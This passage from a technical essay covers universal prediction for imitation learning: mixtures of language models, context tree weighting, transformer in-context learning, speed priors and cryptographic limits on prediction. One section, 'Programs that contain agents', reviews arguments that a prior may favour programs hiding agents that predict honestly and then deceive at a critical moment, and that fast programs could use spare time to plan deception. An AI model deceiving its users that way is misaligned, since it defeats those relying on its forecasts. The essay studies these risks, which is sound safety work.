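| GPT-2 | 1.134 | 1.133 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.449 | 0.446 |

The two small transformers were trained only on Wikipedia text. The counts alone needed 5.17 bits per byte, so combining them with the smallest transformer did much better than either one alone, which a Bayes mixture cannot do. With Llama 3, the gain was under 1 percent.

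Zhang and colleagues prove that the best choice of weights does at least as well as the best member of the mixture. This guarantee is weak because the weights can all go to that member, and it does not cover weights fitted on a small sample. Fitting the weight for the 3.2-million-parameter transformer took 152 billion operations, while fine-tuning the network on the same sample took 182 billion and twice the memory. Fine-tuning gave a better result, with 2.84 bits per byte against 2.97 for mixing, but mixing did better for the smallest transformer.

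*StateSMix* (2026) trains a small network from scratch on the file it is compressing and adds evidence from n-gram counts on the logarithmic scale. The counts improved compression by a further 4.1 percent. Outside language, *AdaWeather* (2026) applies online weighting to probabilistic weather forecasts, where the best forecaster varies from place to place.

In these experiments, mixing helped most when the models had learned different things. Zhang and colleagues warn that if two models are too similar, the weight of the weaker one may approach zero. An imitator that mixed eight networks trained on much the same text would therefore gain little over the best single network, and would need eight times the computation while it learns.

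## Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting mixes the predictions of variable-order Markov models, too many to list, but needs little computation per symbol. Each model predicts the next symbol from the most recent ones, using more of them in some contexts than in others. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens designed the method for data compression in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995).

### Tree sources

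A tree source is a random source of symbols with a limited memory, where the length of the memory depends on what is in it. It has a set of contexts, chosen so that every possible past ends in exactly one of them, and each context has its own probabilities for the next symbol. Willems and colleagues give an example with three contexts:

- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
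- If the last two bits were 10, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3.
- If the last two bits were 00, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5.

The contexts are the leaves of a tree whose root is the empty context. The path from the root to the leaf that applies follows the branch for the latest symbol, then the branch for the symbol before it, and so on. The depth of the tree is the length of its longest context.

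An ordinary Markov model of order D has separate next-symbol probabilities for every string of D symbols, so it often has to learn the same probabilities separately for many strings. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) describes a source with three symbols and a memory of up to five symbols. Its tree has 13 leaves and needs 26 parameters, while the ordinary model of order 5 needs 486.

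The predictor knows neither the tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. Context tree weighting averages over both.

### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

Consider a single context that a zeros and b ones have followed so far. The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a one is

(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

The KT estimator's probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 after one zero. Laplace's rule is the same except that it adds 1 to each count instead of 1/2. Both are Bayes mixtures over every possible bias θ of a coin. Laplace's rule uses a uniform prior, while the KT prior has a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

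Multiplying the successive estimates gives the KT probability of the whole string, which depends only on the two counts. Willems and colleagues prove that this probability's log loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight, by at most ½ log₂(a + b) + 1 bits.

The mixture inequality alone doesn't give this limit, because a continuous prior gives zero weight to any single bias. But n symbols aren't enough to distinguish biases within roughly 1/√n of one another. A range of that width typically has a prior weight of about 1/√n, and the logarithm of one over that weight is about ½ log n. The prior's extra weight near 0 and 1 makes the limit hold there too. On a sequence of a million zeros, the KT estimate loses about 11 bits in total and Laplace's rule loses about 20.

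### The recursion

Choose a maximum depth D. For every context s of at most D symbols, count the zeros and ones that have followed it, and let KT(s) be the KT probability of those symbols. Then give each context a value P(s), starting with the longest contexts and working back to the root:

- If s has length D, then P(s) = KT(s).
- If s is shorter, then P(s) = ½ · KT(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s).

Here 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend s one symbol further into the past. The value at the root is the probability the method assigns to the whole string. The predicted probability of a given next symbol is the root's value after that symbol is appended to the string, divided by the root's value before.

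The recursion looks like a rule of thumb, but it computes a Bayes mixture exactly. With D = 2 it expands to

P(root) = ½ · KT(root) + ½ · [½ · KT(0) + ½ · KT(00) · KT(10)] · [½ · KT(1) + ½ · KT(01) · KT(11)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives five terms, one for each tree of depth 2 or less. The root alone has weight 1/2, and the other four trees have weight 1/8 each. With D = 3, each bracket contains five terms, so there are 25 products plus the root alone, or 26 trees. Each additional level squares the number of trees and adds one, which gives 677 trees for D = 4 and 458,330 for D = 5.

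The recursion contributes a factor of 1/2 for each of a tree's nodes above depth D, whether the node branches or is a leaf. A tree with Γ such nodes therefore has prior weight 2^(−Γ). These weights sum to 1 and favour small trees, much as Solomonoff's prior favours short programs.

A new symbol changes the counts only in the contexts that match the most recent symbols. There is one such context for each length from 0 to D, so an update visits D + 1 nodes. With D = 48, the number of trees in the mixture has about 50 trillion digits, but each update visits only 49 nodes. Memory use is also modest, since each symbol adds at most D + 1 nodes.

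### An example with two trees

Suppose the string 01010101 follows a 1, and D = 1. The only two trees are the root alone, which ignores the past, and the tree with contexts 0 and 1.

With the root alone, the counts are four zeros and four ones, and the symbols that occur get probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16. This is the alternating sequence on which Laplace's rule fails, and a single KT estimate fails in the same way, since it never gives the symbol that occurs a probability above 1/2.

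In the two-context tree, a 0 follows every 1 and a 1 follows every 0. Each context gives its four symbols probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, which multiply to 0.273. The probability of the whole string is the square of this product.

| Predictor | Probability of the string | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Root alone | 0.00107 | 9.87 |
| Contexts 0 and 1 | 0.0748 | 3.74 |
| Mixture of both trees | 0.0379 | 4.72 |

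Without knowing the tree in advance, the mixture therefore needs 0.98 bits more than the two-context tree alone, just under the limit of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. By the end of the string, the two-context tree has 98.6 percent of the weight, and the mixture predicts that the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.894, compared with 0.9 for that tree alone.

### The redundancy bound

In data compression the usual word for regret is redundancy. Take any binary string of n symbols and any tree source with L leaves, depth at most D and any probabilities at its leaves. If n is at least L, the log loss of context tree weighting exceeds the source's own by at most

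Γ + L · (½ log₂(n/L) + 1) bits.

(A compressor loses up to 2 more bits in turning probabilities into a file.)

Γ is the part of the limit that comes from not knowing the tree. By the mixture inequality, it equals the logarithm of one over the tree's weight, and it is at most 2L − 1. The rest of the limit comes from not knowing the probabilities. It is the sum of the KT limits over the leaves, and it is largest when each leaf gets an equal share of the data. In the example, Γ is 1 and the two leaves add at most 2 bits each, so the limit is 5 bits. The mixture lost 4.72 bits on that string, which is within this limit, since a source that alternates with certainty loses nothing.

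For a tree with 100 leaves and a string of a million bits, learning the tree adds at most 199 bits to the code length and learning the probabilities adds at most 764, for a total of about 0.001 bits per symbol. If the tree is no deeper than ten, an ordinary Markov model of order 10 could represent the same source, but learning the probabilities for its 1,024 contexts could add up to 6,109 bits by the same calculation.

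Other methods can't do much better than context tree weighting. Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, derives from a theorem of Jorma Rissanen that essentially no predictor can have an added loss below ½ log n per parameter. This limit holds even on average, except for a negligible share of parameter values.

### How much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives

The guarantee against the best member of the class survives for every string, and a computer can evaluate the mixture exactly.

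The class itself is far smaller. It contains only laws that span at most D symbols, which are among what Carnap called laws of finite span. It excludes the law about prime-numbered positions at any depth. It also excludes the rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one, because the opening bracket may be arbitrarily far back.

Even for sources inside the class, the total error grows without limit. If the source is a fair coin, a short program can specify a bias of exactly 1/2, so Solomonoff's prior gives that bias positive weight, and the total expected squared error of Solomonoff prediction stays bounded. Context tree weighting spreads its prior over all biases and can only approach 1/2 by counting flips. Over a million fair flips, the log loss of a single KT estimate is about 10 bits higher than that of the true source, and the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of flips.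 The error per symbol still shrinks to zero. Kontoyiannis proves that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the source belongs to the class and keeps returning to each of its contexts.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) uses context tree weighting inside a reward-seeking agent. For sources outside the model class, it relies on the general bound that adds a model's KL divergence from the source. If every tree is slightly wrong at every step, that bound doesn't force the errors towards zero.

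Willems and colleagues also report a variant with no limit on depth. For any stationary and ergodic source (roughly, one whose statistics stay the same over time and can be seen in any single long run), the variant's average loss per symbol approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve. This result covers many sources that aren't trees, but it gives no rate of convergence. I wouldn't rely on it for an imitator, since people change their habits.

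### Larger alphabets

The recursion works for any finite alphabet, with one branch per symbol at each node. Kontoyiannis and colleagues prove that it still gives the exact mixture. However, the loss from learning the probabilities rises to (m − 1)/2 times log n per leaf for an alphabet of m symbols, which is a serious problem for text stored as bytes, where m is 256. If the same letter follows a context 1,000 times in a row, a direct KT estimate over 256 symbols loses about 574 bits.

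Binary decomposition avoids most of this loss. It predicts each byte one bit at a time, with a separate binary predictor for each of the 255 possible sequences of earlier bits in the byte (including none). A context that always precedes the same letter uses only eight of these predictors, so the loss over 1,000 repetitions falls to about 46 bits.

### Switching between trees

The best tree may change over time. A small tree often predicts better early on because it has few probabilities to learn, while a larger one predicts better once there is enough data. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaces the average at each node with a method related to fixed share. The mixture then includes predictors that switch from one tree to another, and the computation per symbol is still proportional to D.

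Their bound adds (d + 1) · log₂ n bits, where d is the depth of the tree in the comparison. For a tree of depth ten and a million bits of data, that is 219 bits. They let the switching rate fall as one over the total number of symbols seen. They first tried using the number seen in each context, but this predicted poorly and they could not prove a competitive bound for it.

On the Calgary Corpus, with contexts of 48 bits (six characters), the basic switching method produced files up to 7 percent smaller than basic context tree weighting, and at worst 1.5 percent larger. It kept a similar advantage after both methods were refined, although the refined versions tied at 2.18 bits per character on the first book in the corpus. One refinement multiplies a context's counts by 0.98 at each update, so older symbols gradually lose influence. The proof of the bound doesn't cover this change, so it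 doesn't apply to the version that gave the best results.

### Bayesian context trees

Kontoyiannis and colleagues turned the method into a general statistical tool. They replace the factor of 1/2 with an adjustable prior probability β that a node is a leaf. They show that keeping the larger of the two terms at each node, instead of their sum, finds the most probable tree, and that a further algorithm finds the next most probable ones. Because the recursion gives the total probability of the data, they can also calculate the exact posterior probability of any tree. A user can then see which parts of the past a tree uses for prediction and how probable that tree is given the data. They applied these methods to a recording of about four million samples of neural activity, with memory lengths of up to 1,500.

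*Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) extends context tree weighting by letting the designer give each context its own prior weight while keeping the calculation exact. *bacontrees* (2026), a software package for context tree models, includes the 1995 method as a special case. *Directed Information* (2026) describes estimators that use context tree weighting to measure how much one sequence helps predict another. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) scores the output of language models with a tree over the last 20 bits of text, and freezes the tree's counts so that it can't adapt to the text it is scoring.

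### Do transformers learn the same method?

A transformer with fixed weights can still adapt to its input, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Tree sources are a good test of this ability because the best possible predictor is known.

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (2024), Zhou, Tian and Diggavi trained small transformers on strings from randomly drawn tree sources with three symbols and contexts of up to five symbols. Each string came from a new source, so a network had to infer the tree and its probabilities from the string itself. The sources were drawn from the prior that context tree weighting assumes, with a probability of 0.15 that a node shallower than the maximum depth is a leaf. No predictor can therefore have a lower expected loss than context tree weighting, and the experiment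 tests how close a network comes to that loss.

One-layer transformers did only slightly better than a predictor that uses only overall symbol frequencies. Almost all transformers with two or more layers stayed close to context tree weighting throughout strings of 1,536 symbols, and the gains from extra layers seemed to level off at four. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard way to combine counts from contexts of different lengths, did poorly.

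To explain how a transformer could do this, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the forecast of context tree weighting as a weighted average of D + 1 KT estimates, one for each length of the current context. The weight of a length is the posterior probability that the true tree has its leaf there. They then designed a transformer with D + 2 layers that computes this average:

1. The first layer copies the most recent symbols into each position.
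2. The second layer finds earlier positions with the same recent symbols and collects statistics on what came next.
3. The remaining D layers carry out the recursion, one level of the tree at a time.

The trained networks' attention patterns fit the first two steps. In one case, an attention head attended to exactly the earlier positions where the last three symbols matched the current ones.

Transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers did considerably worse. Attention averages over positions, so it gives proportions, but the recursion requires counts. Three ones out of four and 300 out of 400 are the same proportion, but the larger sample is much better evidence about whether a longer context matters. When Zhou and colleagues built the first two layers by hand and trained the rest, performance fell as they removed information about the counts.

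These results don't establish that trained transformers run the recursion. The construction for contexts of five symbols has seven layers, but two-layer networks do well, so they must be using some approximation. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether training would ever find the full construction.

Markov chains of fixed order are easier, because the network doesn't have to infer a tree. Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, prove that two layers are enough to represent the necessary counting rule for any order. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) finds that a transformer trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains infers the order from the string. The transformer uses short contexts when they suffice, even though longer ones could represent both kinds of chain.

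Transformers can also learn regularities that context tree weighting ignores. In a context tree, each leaf has its own independent probabilities, so evidence from one leaf never helps at another. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sources where such evidence does help. In one source, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden parts that change independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs differs for every string. The table gives the regret on the next symbol after 1,024 symbols, relative to a predictor that knows the source exactly.

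| Predictor | Regret (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Bayes mixture that treats each context separately | 0.124 |
| Transformers with two layers | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Transformers with eight layers and more training | 0.040 |
| Bayes mixture that knows how the sources are built | 0.038 |

The larger transformers' forecasts were close to the best possible, and their loss was about a third of that of the mixture that learns each context from scratch.

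This advantage depends on the test data resembling the training data. In another experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on pairs with a fixed code and 64 symbols, then shuffled the symbols. After 1,024 symbols the transformer still had a regret of 2.31 bits per symbol. A Bayes mixture with the same assumptions did almost as badly, and its regret can't fall much below 2.24 bits, however long the string is. A context tree of depth 1 over the 64 symbols can represent the shuffled source, so context tree weighting would eventually learn it. But it would have to estimate 4,032 probabilities, which would take far more than 1,024 symbols.

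## Speed priors

Context tree weighting runs quickly because it leaves out most of Solomonoff's model class. A speed prior keeps every program but gives less weight to those that take a long time to run. This makes the prior computable, though still very slow, and preserves part of Solomonoff's guarantee. The idea grew out of a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973.

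### Levin search

Levin search looks for a program that prints a given string x. It works in phases because running programs one at a time could get stuck on one that never halts. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets, and each new phase doubles it.

A program that needs t steps to print x succeeds in phase i if |p| + log₂ t is at most i. The smallest value of this sum is the string's Kt complexity:

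Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)), over all programs p that print x.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because one can run the phases until x appears. For example, if a 20-bit program takes 1,000 steps, its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is just under 30, so it succeeds in phase 30. The first 30 phases take about 62 billion steps. The search time grows almost in proportion to the program's running time, but it doubles with each extra bit of program length.

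### From the search to a prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He wanted a probability distribution over possible histories of the universe, and postulated that everything the search cannot compute within t steps should have a total probability of 1/t. He concluded that the probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), and that apparently random events such as beta decay must follow the output of a short, fast program. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he presented the prior as a basis for computable prediction.

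To sample from Schmidhuber's prior, pick phase i with probability 2^(−i), then feed the machine random bits under that phase's time limits. The probability of getting x is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the first sum runs over all phases and the second over the programs that print x in phase i. A program first succeeds when i is about |p| + log₂ t, and it succeeds again in every later phase. Adding up these contributions gives a total proportional to 2^(−2|p|)/t. Length counts twice, because a long program has to wait for a late phase and random bits are also less likely to spell it out.

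Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts length once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x.

The difference matters when one program is shorter and another is faster. The table compares a 100-bit program that takes 10^3 steps with a 90-bit program that takes 10^9. Each entry is the negative logarithm of the program's weight, so a lower entry means a higher weight.

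| Prior | 100 bits, 10^3 steps | 90 bits, 10^9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 100 | 90 |
| S_Kt | 110.0 | 119.9 |
| S_Fast (Schmidhuber) | 210.0 | 209.9 |

S_Kt gives the fast program nearly 1,000 times the weight of the slow one, a difference of about 10 bits. Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, gives the two almost equal weight. Shortening a program by one bit offsets a doubling of its running time under S_Kt and a quadrupling under S_Fast.

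The running time t covers the whole record so far, so the penalty grows with the data. A program that needs n³ steps to print n symbols loses 60 bits by the millionth symbol, which is a small penalty for that much data. A program that needs 2^n steps loses n bits, as much as a predictor that treats every symbol as a coin flip, so it has no useful influence. Filan and colleagues prove that under S_Kt, as under Schmidhuber's prior, programs much slower than the fastest correct one contribute a vanishing share of the total.

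### What the priors can learn

The main theorem about S_Kt covers sources that are estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. At each step, the predictor chooses the guess with the lowest expected loss, and its actual loss is between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the source. The expected total loss from using S_Kt exceeds L by at most

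2D + 2√(L · D), with D = O(log n) after n symbols.

D is the KL divergence between the source and the prior over those n symbols. For Solomonoff's prior, D stays below a constant, so the time penalty worsens the bound on D by a factor that grows with log n. Suppose that D is 100 after a million symbols and the loss is the number of mistakes. If the source is deterministic, L is 0 and S_Kt makes at most 200 mistakes. If an informed predictor would make 100,000 mistakes, S_Kt may make up to about 6,500 more. The constants in D depend on the source, and the theorem doesn't specify them.

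The proof turns the source into a machine that reads programs:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string of length n, with each segment as wide as the string's probability. The machine reads input bits as the digits of a binary fraction, and prints a symbol once the digits so far determine it. Some input of at most log₂(1/μ(x)) + 2 bits then prints x, where μ(x) is the source's probability for x.
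2. The machine runs in polynomial time, because it needs only two probability calculations for each symbol, plus the time to read its input.
3. The universal machine can simulate this machine with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by roughly a polynomial in n.
4. The logarithm of a polynomial is O(log n), which bounds D. Hutter's general loss bound then gives the theorem.

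This is the mixture inequality with a prior weight that shrinks as the data grow. The weight must shrink more slowly than exponentially, because an exponentially shrinking weight is possible even for a predictor that never learns anything. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives every string of length n at least 2^(−n) times its true probability.

For Schmidhuber's prior, the same steps give μ(x)² instead of μ(x). The bound on D then includes the source's entropy, which grows in proportion to n when every symbol is partly random, so the resulting loss bound is trivial. If the sequence is deterministic, μ(x) is 1 and squaring it changes nothing. Filan and colleagues therefore prove that S_Fast makes O(log n) mistakes on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. They suspect that the corresponding result for stochastic sources is false, and the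 question still appears to be open.

S_Fast(x) is at most a constant times M(x)², where M is Solomonoff's prior, because a sum of squares is at most the square of the sum. The expected log loss of S_Fast is therefore at least twice the source's entropy, minus a constant. On fair coin flips, it loses about 2 bits per flip instead of 1. Some of this loss arises because its forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and rescaling them might remove that part.

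If the squaring also applied to individual forecasts, a true probability of 0.9 would become 0.988 after rescaling. The more likely symbol would stay the same, so the number of mistakes might not increase. But an imitator that samples its actions would choose the demonstrator's usual action too often. S_Kt is the safer choice for imitation because people are never fully predictable, and the theorem for S_Kt covers stochastic sources.

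### Running time

Schmidhuber proved that his prior is computable but gave no bound on the time needed to compute it. Filan and colleagues calculate both priors to any chosen relative accuracy by running the phases of Levin search and adding up their contributions. They stop when the remaining phases can add only a small share of the total.

For S_Fast, the contributions still missing after k phases add up to at most 2^(−k). A program can contain the string it prints, so a string of n bits has a prior of at least about 2^(−2n). Slightly more than 2n phases are therefore enough to approximate the prior, which takes time exponential in n. A typical string of 50 bits requires more than 10^30 steps.

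S_Kt takes far longer. There are 2^k programs of k bits, and each could finish soon after reading its k bits, so together they might contribute about 1/k. Getting 1/k below 2^(−n) takes about 2^n phases, so the total time is doubly exponential in n. For a typical 10-bit string, the number of steps has more than 600 digits.

A better algorithm may exist, but no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, its diagonal sequence, on which the predictor is wrong at every step, would also be computable in polynomial time. That would contradict the loss theorems, which would allow only O(log n) mistakes on such a sequence. More generally, no polynomial-time predictor can learn every sequence computable in polynomial time, because its own diagonal sequence is one of them. How quickly such a predictor can learn sources within a fixed time limit is a question for cryptography.

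Both priors take less time to compute along sequences that are themselves easy to compute. If a program p prints the sequence in polynomial time, approximating S_Fast along it also takes polynomial time, while S_Kt takes exponential time. Forecasting requires the prior of the wrong next symbol as well as the right one. The time for S_Fast remains polynomial because a program can run p for n symbols and then print any chosen bit, with about 2 log₂ n extra bits to specify n. However, the polynomial includes a factor of about 2^(2|p|), which is more than 10^60 for a 100-bit program, so the computation is infeasible in practice even for easy sequences.

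Fixing limits in advance can save computation time. Filan and colleagues describe a method, published by Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time and learns every source within a chosen polynomial time limit and a logarithmic limit on program length. It can fail on a source that needs a higher power of n, whereas S_Kt covers all powers. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a speed prior with a fixed program length and states that convergence to the full prior is not guaranteed.

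### Programs that contain agents

A time penalty might also make a predictor safer. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a prior based on program length may favour programs that contain agents with aims of their own. Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so a program can predict what a person types by simulating a universe. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe where intelligent beings evolve, along with a rule for reading symbols from some part of it. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be using the prior to make decisions. They could simulate that user's world and make the symbols read from their own universe match the user's data. Once the program simulating them had gained a high weight, they could give a false forecast at an important moment.

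Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the beings arrive at the deception by reasoning, without it being written into the program.

The mixture bound allows a program to match an accurate model for a while and then lead the mixture to a false forecast. Suppose the program is 10 bits shorter than the accurate model and has made the same forecasts so far. Its weight is then about 1,000 times higher, so the mixture's next forecast is close to the program's. If that forecast is false, it adds about 10 bits to the mixture's log loss, which is within the bound.

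Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the argument as it applies to imitators of people. The beings don't know whose data they need to match, so they must choose at random from the worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter claim that a program that sampled directly from those worlds would be simpler than one that first produced beings to do it. Finding the right person within the chosen world also takes as many bits for the beings as for an honest model.

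Cole Wyeth is less dismissive in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Beings who care only about decision makers would ignore lifeless places, so their program doesn't have to specify all of the person's location. But they must also evolve early in a simple universe, care about influencing other universes, and have enough computing power to simulate them. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. His guess seems reasonable, but it depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

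A speed prior penalises a program for the time it takes to simulate the beings' universe, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. If the program with the beings takes 10^60 times as long as the honest model, S_Kt penalises it by an extra 199 bits. If that program is also 10,000 bits shorter than the honest model, it still gets much more weight.

Dividing by t^51 instead of t would reverse that result. An honest model that takes n³ steps would then lose about 3,050 bits instead of 60 by the millionth symbol. A penalty that grew exponentially with running time would exclude even more of the slow programs, but the loss theorem would no longer hold.

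Jessica Taylor doubts that a speed prior would work. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, she argues that a program can reason abstractly about what such beings would do instead of simulating their universe, and that this reasoning may be both short and fast. A commenter asks how the program could determine which false forecast to give without simulating the beings. Rough reasoning about their aims might be enough, but nobody has shown that it would beat an honest model.

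*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty for the beings. Any predictor that people can run must limit or penalise slow programs. If its class of programs includes the beings' own universe, simulating the predictor means simulating themselves, which is always slower than living through the events. Their simulation would reach the important moment only after it had passed in their own world. A reply in the same discussion points out that they could use shortcuts, much as an expert can guess how a government chooses among its advisers without simulating the government. They need only predict more efficiently than the outer search, which seems easy because searching through all programs is so inefficient.

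Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* identifies a related weakness. The fastest way to solve many tasks may be to search for a suitable model, and the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. A time penalty on the whole program may therefore fail to penalise an agent that the program finds. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews attempts to solve this problem and reports Paul Colognese's argument for penalising average running time instead of the maximum. Under a limit on the maximum, a program could use the spare time on easy inputs to plan a deception.

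Another option is to penalise memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves a safety result for a reward-seeking agent by assuming that any harmful model that predicts accurately enough uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The assumption is plausible for a program that simulates a civilisation to predict one person, but much less certain for one that reasons in the abstract, as Taylor describes.

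## Cryptographic limits on efficient prediction

Speed priors are slow to compute partly because they still include slow programs. A designer could instead mix only programs that finish within t steps, and give the predictor more time, say t² or t³ steps. Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because the sequence that defeats such a predictor takes more than t steps to produce. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin found that fast prediction for all fast programs is possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most of cryptography depends on such functions existing.

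The mixture itself is easy to define. Feed random bits to a universal machine, stop it after t steps and read what it has printed. The output follows the time-bounded universal distribution. Now take any source, meaning a program that turns random bits into data, with a description of s bits. The machine's random bits happen to begin with that description with a probability of roughly 2^(−s), and the remaining bits then serve as the source's own coin flips. The mixture therefore gives every string at least about 2^(−s) times the source's probability, so its regret is about s bits, however long the data. (Strictly, the bound is a constant times s, and the machine needs polynomially more time than the source, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, explain.)

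Drawing a sample from this mixture takes one run of the machine. An imitator has a different task, because it has to continue a record that someone else began.

### Sampling, evaluating and continuing

Someone studying an unknown distribution may want a sampler, which produces new examples, or an evaluator, which gives the probability of any string. Having one does not automatically provide the other. Michael Kearns and colleagues set out a formal theory of learning distributions in 1994, and Goldberg and colleagues use the version in which the learner must produce a sampler.

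A pseudorandom generator gives a distribution that is easy to sample from but hard to evaluate probabilities for. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has 256. Anyone who knows the generator can sample from its output distribution by picking a random seed and running the generator on it. An evaluator would have to give each possible output a probability of at least 2^(−128) and every other string zero. At most one 256-bit string in 2^128 is a possible output, so a random string almost always gets zero. A fast evaluator would therefore be a fast test that distinguishes the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

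A distribution can also be easy to evaluate but hard to sample from. Let f be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and let y be a known output of f. Suppose the distribution assigns probability 1 to the x for which f(x) = y. We can find any string's probability by computing f on it and checking whether the result is y, but sampling requires inverting f.

Forecasting requires the probabilities of prefixes as well as those of whole strings. Goldberg and colleagues describe a source that prints a pseudorandom generator's output and then the seed. The probability of a complete string is easy to evaluate by running the generator on the seed and comparing the result with the first part. But a predictor given only the first part must recover the seed to predict what comes next.

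A person could do something similar by choosing two large prime numbers, then writing down their product in the morning and the primes themselves in the afternoon. An imitator that starts in the morning can choose its own primes and behave just as the person would, but one that takes over at noon has to factor the person's product, and factoring is a standard candidate for a hard problem.

### Data that no fast learner can predict

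A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and returns one bit. Without the key, no fast program can distinguish it from a table of independent coin flips, even after requesting the bits for many inputs of its choice. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

A source that repeatedly prints a random 128-bit input, followed by the function's bit for that input, has a short, fast program consisting of a 128-bit key and some fixed code. A Bayes mixture over all 2^128 keys would lose at most 128 bits on the function's answers, so it would guess wrong at most 128 times. But it would need to check about 3 × 10^38 keys, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys per second.

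Goldberg and colleagues prove that no fast learner can do appreciably better than chance here. Suppose that one did, and was right 51 percent of the time for a typical key:

1. Take a black box that contains either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a table of coin flips. Give the learner examples from the box.
2. Ask the learner for the bit at a new random input, and compare its guess with the box's answer.
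3. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the guess is right 51 percent of the time. If it contains the table, the guess is right half the time, because the answer is a coin flip unrelated to the examples. (After a million examples, the chance that the new input has already appeared is about 3 × 10^(−33).)
4. Some tens of thousands of repetitions reveal the difference, so the learner has provided a fast test that distinguishes the function from coin flips. By definition no such test exists.

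Over a million answers, a fast learner therefore loses about a million bits, and the mixture at most 128.

This limits prediction more than Putnam's argument does. A diagonal sequence defeats only the predictor used to build it, whereas a pseudorandom function with a random key defeats practically every fast predictor. The exceptions are predictors that happen to contain the key.

Goldberg and colleagues rank five goals for learning from fast sources. The most demanding is to predict arbitrary sequences, and the least demanding is to do slightly better than coin flipping, averaged over both the rule and the inputs. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm achieves even the least demanding goal for unrestricted circuits.

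### Universal extrapolation and one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin called their version of the task universal extrapolation. A fast program runs on random bits, and the predictor sees the beginning of its output. The predictor must then sample a continuation with nearly the right probability, and it must be able to do this for every fast program. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) restates the 1990 result as an equivalence: universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist.

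One half of the argument uses a program that chooses a random x, prints f(x) and then prints x, where f is a one-way function. Anyone who can predict what the program prints after f(x) can invert f.

The other half turns an inverter into a predictor. For any fixed program, the function that maps its random bits to the first part of its output is fast to compute, so if no one-way functions exist, some fast algorithm inverts it on typical outputs. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown in 1989 how to strengthen such an inverter so that it chooses almost uniformly among all the strings of random bits that produce the known output. Running the program on the chosen string and reading past the known part gives a continuation with nearly the right probability.

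If the program is a universal machine, its random bits include the description of another program. The inverter then picks an explanation of the data at random, with probability close to its current weight in the mixture. This is the same shortcut as sampling from an ensemble by picking one member and using it to generate the rest of the data, except that the ensemble contains every fast program and nobody has to list them.

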